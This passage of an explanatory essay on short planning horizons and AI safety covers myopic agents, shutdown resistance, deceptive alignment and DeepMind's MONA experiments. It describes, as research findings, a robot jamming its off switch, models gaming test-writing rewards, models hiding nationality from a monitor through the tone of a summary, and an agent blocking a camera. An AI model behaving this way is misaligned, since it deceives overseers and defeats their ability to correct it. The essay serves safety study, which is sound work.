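When they wrote, reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Newsroom America reports that it has since driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success takes a long time to confirm. This fits their view that AI does best on work that others can judge quickly, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from the world or only from present training methods.

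Several readers of the essay replied that the comparison with the weather goes too far. Weather returns to its seasonal average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, and an agent that builds them up can benefit for a long time. Some agents will be much better than others at making technology grow, which weakens the reply that a simple rule already captures steady growth and extra forecasting skill adds little.

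The test scores are also weak evidence. If charm, luck or family connections matter at all in becoming a chief executive, selecting for them lowers the average test score of those who succeed, even if intelligence always helps. We also can't determine from scores within the human range what happens far beyond it. The forecasting tournaments are a more direct test, because the best programs should stop improving once they reach the limit of what anyone can predict. Programs that have only just caught up with the best people could be at that limit or could still be improving.

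Another reply is that developers will lengthen horizons to fix failures at short ones. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write code for its website and scores each change by how well the site runs over the next day. The system may learn to score well in ways that do damage later, for example by hiding errors. Once the company notices, the obvious remedy is to score each change over a month. The system can then learn tricks whose damage takes more than a month to show, giving the company a reason to lengthen the period again. The company could instead have experts approve changes without waiting for results, but it would then lose the benefit of information that the system has and the experts lack.

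Others object that Barak and Edelman treat planning as only a matter of prediction. Replying to Heninger and Johnson, who use pinball to illustrate chaos, one reader points out that an expert player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and away from parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. Moving to a more predictable region can help more than improving the model. With an error of 1 cm per step, the delivery robot can predict 36 steps ahead on the floor that slopes towards the walls and 100 on the flat floor. A model ten times as precise would allow only 80 on the sloping floor.

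Another reader adds that chaotic systems are easy to steer because a tiny push can have a large effect later. But the agent has to know the system's state very precisely and keep pushing, since the system drifts away once the pushes stop. Other people or machines that react quickly can also cancel its pushes. An agent that steers this way needs a short commitment period, but it also has to look far enough ahead to see where control will become difficult. A planner with a low discount factor gives little weight to those later difficulties.

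### The price of keeping a horizon short

An engineer who picks the planning discount factor by cross-validation, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, will pick a higher one when the agent has a better model. If the low factor happened to make the agent safer, rerunning the procedure with a better model removes that protection, even though nobody decided to relax a safety rule.

An engineer could instead keep the discount factor fixed for safety as the model improves. The table uses the 2015 bound to compare a horizon fixed at ten steps with the horizon that minimizes the bound. The example problem has ten states, two actions, a true discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

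| Samples of each action in each state | Best effective horizon | Limit on the loss at the best horizon | Limit on the loss at ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,250 | 6 steps | 97 | 98 |
| 425,000 | 62 steps | 69 | 91 |
| 42.5 million | 100 steps | 8 | 90 |

With the smallest data set, the ten-step limit does almost no harm, because the best horizon is shorter than ten steps. With the largest, the bound guarantees a loss of no more than 8 at the agent's full horizon but allows a loss of up to 90 at the fixed horizon. These are worst cases, so real losses would usually be much smaller.

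Still, a company that keeps the limit loses more by doing so as its model improves, so it has a growing reason to remove it. How fast the loss grows depends partly on whether Barak and Edelman are right. Suppose a robot may look only ten steps ahead, and its model's error per step falls from 1 cm to 0.01 mm. The number of predictable steps it must ignore rises from 26 to 164 on the floor that slopes towards the walls, and from 90 to 99,990 on the flat floor.

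## Whether a short horizon makes AI agents safer or only blinder

Some AI safety researchers think a short horizon can remove an agent's motive for dangerous behaviour, even when its world model is accurate.

### The case for myopic agents

The safety argument for short horizons is that an agent that gathers money or computer access, deceives the people who check its work, or stops them from switching it off usually accepts a disadvantage now for a benefit later. If the agent gives later benefits no weight, it has no reason to accept the disadvantage. Engineers can try to build such an agent by training it only on short-term reward, and if they succeed, that motive disappears.

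*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) gives mathematical support for the claim that the benefits of power come later. It proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. A robot that is switched off can't deliver letters or parcels, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on. The theorem describes optimal policies, which training may not find.

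Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 on every step, and the staff will switch it off for good after this step unless it spends the step jamming the switch. If it lets them, it earns 1 in total. If it jams the switch, it earns nothing now and 1 on every later step, which is worth β/(1 − β) at a planning discount factor of β, or 99 at β = 0.99 and 9 at β = 0.9. The robot lets the staff switch it off only if β is below 0.5, an effective horizon of less than two steps.

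A larger reward lowers this threshold. If jamming the switch also let the robot earn 20 a step, β would have to be below about 0.05. Only setting β to zero, or cutting off planning after the present step, removes the motive to jam the switch however large the reward.

### Why a short horizon may not remove the motive

Some kinds of power bring immediate rewards. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the extreme example of an agent that wins its overseer's approval by altering the overseer's brain chemistry. A chatbot that flatters a user gets a better rating in the same conversation. Other people can also reward an agent now for something they want later. A thief who wants a door left unlocked next week could pay a robot today.

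An agent that cares only about the present may still act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode (one complete run of a task). An agent that counts only the present episode should apparently press it. But suppose it assumes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned as it does. If it presses, the previous agent probably pressed too, and it ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas if it refrains, the previous agent probably did too, and it ends up with 0.

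Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. If pressing the button costs 10 in every episode after the thousandth, an agent should refrain when it thinks it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being past that point. The essay uses the button as a model of deception, since a deceptive agent also gives up reward now for more later. Ordinary training works against such reasoning, because an agent that presses always earns 1 more in the episode that the training algorithm is scoring.

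Short-term training also may not produce an agent with short-term aims. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that myopic training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking. A language model learns from text by people who plan for years, and it may imitate their planning. An agent may also learn the goal "deliver parcels" instead of "deliver parcels until midnight", because the version without a deadline is simpler.

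Selection among agents can reward foresight even if each agent's training ignores it. Suppose a company trains 100 robots on their daily results, and every 50 days it replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. A robot that tidies the storeroom on Monday gets no credit in training for the easier work on Tuesday. But it delivers more over the 50 days, so the company copies it.

Training could even favour long-term aims, because they give an agent with the wrong goal a reason to hide it. Suppose a robot has learned to care only about blue parcels. If it is short-sighted, it neglects the other parcels and loses reward, and training changes it. If it also cares about the following months, it has a reason to carry every parcel until training ends, to avoid being changed, so it earns more reward. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce it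 this way, since correcting the robot's goal would also increase its reward.

### Harm without a hostile aim

An agent with a short horizon can also miss harms that develop slowly. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith points out that people want AI systems to avoid harm in the far future even when their tasks are short. Developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that won't go off for a decade. Nobody would accept an assistant that finished today's task in a way that poisoned the drinking water a century later.

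Suppose the robot can pour a can of solvent down a drain instead of carrying it to the waste store. This saves 1, but the solvent reaches a well 20 steps later. At a planning factor of 0.5, where the robot no longer gains by jamming the switch, the harm to the well is discounted to about a millionth of its size, so the robot will pour the solvent away unless the harm is more than a million times as large as the saving.

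The robot doesn't have to be hostile to do this. An agent with no reason to jam the switch has no reason to keep it working either, so the robot may also damage the means of controlling it. For example, it would delete its activity log if that freed memory for its current job.

Whether a short horizon's protection outweighs its failure to foresee later harm depends on what the agent can do. A program that only opens and closes a reservoir's valves has few ways to gain power, so a short horizon mainly makes it more likely to drain the reservoir. An agent with a company's passwords and bank account has many more ways both to gain power and to cause damage that builds up slowly.

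### People as the source of foresight

Defenders of myopic agents reply that people can supply the missing foresight. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and optimises only for the reward the person gives for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good step without being able to invent it, the system earns the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to the billion. Carlsmith thinks much research on AI safety, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, could work this way.

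People may not be able to check every task, and a system could learn to suggest plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith considers this less dangerous than a system that plans to seize power, because it would optimise only for the approval of whoever judges its plans. He also thinks that someone could turn a capable short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, and that companies may train for long-term goals anyway because they want results such as a year's profit.

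Judging an action before its results arrive also wastes information. If an AI assistant emails a customer, ordinary training can base the reward on the customer's reply, but myopic training requires someone to judge the email immediately. This disadvantage matters most for results that take days or months. Under either kind of training, someone has to predict effects that take decades, because nobody can wait for them.

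The judge's rating plays the same role as a terminal value. If every rating equalled the action's true long-run value, a myopic agent would behave exactly like one with a long horizon, and would jam the switch if that had the highest value. The method is safer only because a person who sees that the robot is about to jam the switch can give that action a low rating, regardless of its effect on deliveries.

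The agent may influence its overseer, though. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded to approve the plan, but one who doesn't will find it harder to predict the novel's effects.

### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a training method in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They wanted to prevent reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Flattery is a single-step example. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent must combine at least two steps, none of which earns the reward alone.

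Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its total discounted reward, while MONA trains it to choose the action at each step that maximises only

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and A(s, a) is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a group of people or another AI model, but must make the estimate without seeing what the action led to.

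The agent first works through complete episodes. The training program then treats each recorded step as a separate episode and adds the approval to that step's reward. A standard learning algorithm makes the highly rewarded actions more likely. If the agent's second action earns a high reward, its first action gets no credit for making that possible.

The researchers proved that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its present action.

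### The three experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using the same rewards.

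After about 500 training steps, the ordinary models typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, for example, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the applications so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

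The ordinary models scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary models' scores fell sharply. The MONA models' scores stayed at about the best level possible without using nationality.

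The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, minus a small penalty for each step. The researchers intended the agent to push in only one box, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both.

With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time behaved as intended, while longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even when the errors were large, it performed well without cheating at some horizons. MONA also corrected an agent that always cheated at the start of training, so it does more than prevent agents from discovering how to cheat.

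The approval must not depend on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based the approval for each summary on the decision that an unchanging copy of the model made from it. The model writing the summaries learned to signal nationality to this copy through tone, and the cheating returned.

### What MONA costs

MONA almost inevitably earns less measured reward than ordinary training. The researchers' example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have given the move a low rating, so a program trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it.

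In theory, if the approval reflects the value of following an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But performance doesn't improve steadily as the horizon lengthens from one step to its full length. The researchers constructed a problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Engineers therefore have to make each step small enough that the overseer can judge it and it can't do unacceptable damage. A more capable agent can do more in one step, so its steps may have to be shorter. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because people could still detect and correct most cheating. They intended it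 for later systems whose cheating people might miss.

Heath's 2026 follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined how much the method depends on a good overseer. Heath first checked the published data from the grid experiment. After ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 per cent. After MONA training with perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

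Heath then replaced the perfect approval with ratings from two small learned models, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. These agents were trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most results come from a single run. An agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

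### Valuing the options an action destroys

An engineer can also make an agent careful about later consequences without specifying them all. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, considered an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal. At every step there is a probability p that a person reveals the goal, and the agent then pursues it as well as it can. Until then, the agent does best by planning with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

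(1 − p) × (average reward in this state over all possible goals) + p × (average value of this state over all possible goals).

The second average assumes that the agent knows the goal and pursues it perfectly from that state. The discount factor is lower because the period of uncertainty may end at any step. With a risk of interruption, the later rewards would disappear, but here the agent goes on to pursue the revealed goal, and its success depends on the state its earlier actions led to.

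Suppose γ is 0.99 and p is 0.1, so the planning factor is 0.891 and the effective horizon is about nine steps. The robot can save 1 by taking a short cut that crushes a crate, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its true goal will require the crate's contents, which would then be worth 30. Their expected value is 6, or about 5.4 after discounting for the wait until the robot learns its goal. This is more than the saving, so the robot takes the longer route. If the engineer lowered the planning factor to 0.891 without adding the second part of the reward, the robot would crush the crate.

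Turner and colleagues used this set-up to test an existing penalty on side effects. The penalty reduces the agent's reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue 20 randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small grid, the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, and in another it could bump into a person.

They then scored the agents on 1,000 random goals, as if each goal had been revealed after ten steps. In the grid with the crate, the agent with the penalty did better than an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of the goals. In the grid with the person, it did better on 49 per cent, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed.

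Preserving options can conflict with the safety argument, because an agent that values its ability to pursue many goals also values its own power. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent may stop people from correcting it. Their theorem rules this out by assuming that the person reveals the goal at a time the agent can't influence. The penalty in their experiments counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it would discourage the robot from jamming the switch, because jamming it would leave the robot able to do far more than if it did nothing.

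### Accuracy and safety as reasons for a short horizon

Under the accuracy argument, an engineer should choose whichever horizon gives the best long-run results with the agent's model, whereas under the safety argument a short horizon is preferable even if the results are worse. The accuracy argument assumes a correct reward and an imperfect model, but the safety argument applies even to a perfect model if the reward leaves out something people care about. *MONA* makes a similar distinction between overfitting and reward hacking, which can happen even when an agent generalises perfectly.

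In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns a measured reward of 2, ignoring the small penalty for each step, while the intended behaviour earns 1. The researchers' standard gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so by that standard blocking the camera is worth 0. An engineer who chose the horizon by cross-validation would score each policy by the measured reward, and with enough data would select a horizon long enough for the agent to block the camera.

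| | The reward covers everything people care about | The reward leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| The model is poor | Accuracy favours a short horizon, and safety adds no further reason | Both favour a short horizon |
| The model is accurate | Accuracy favours the true horizon, and safety gives no reason to object | Accuracy favours a long horizon, and safety favours a short one |

Even when both arguments support a short horizon, they may not support the same one. With a planning factor of 0.6, which is in the range that worked best in Jiang and colleagues' random problems, jamming the switch would be worth 1.5 to the robot. It would still prefer that to the reward of 1 for letting the staff switch it off.

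As the learned world model improves, the accuracy argument supports raising the planning factor. But the safety argument for keeping it low also becomes stronger, because an accurate long-range model makes a long scheme more likely to succeed.

An engineer who limits the horizon for safety also needs another way to prevent harms that appear after the horizon ends, such as an overseer's approval or a penalty on side effects. If the overseer can't foresee such a harm and the penalty doesn't cover it, the agent will have no reason to avoid it.
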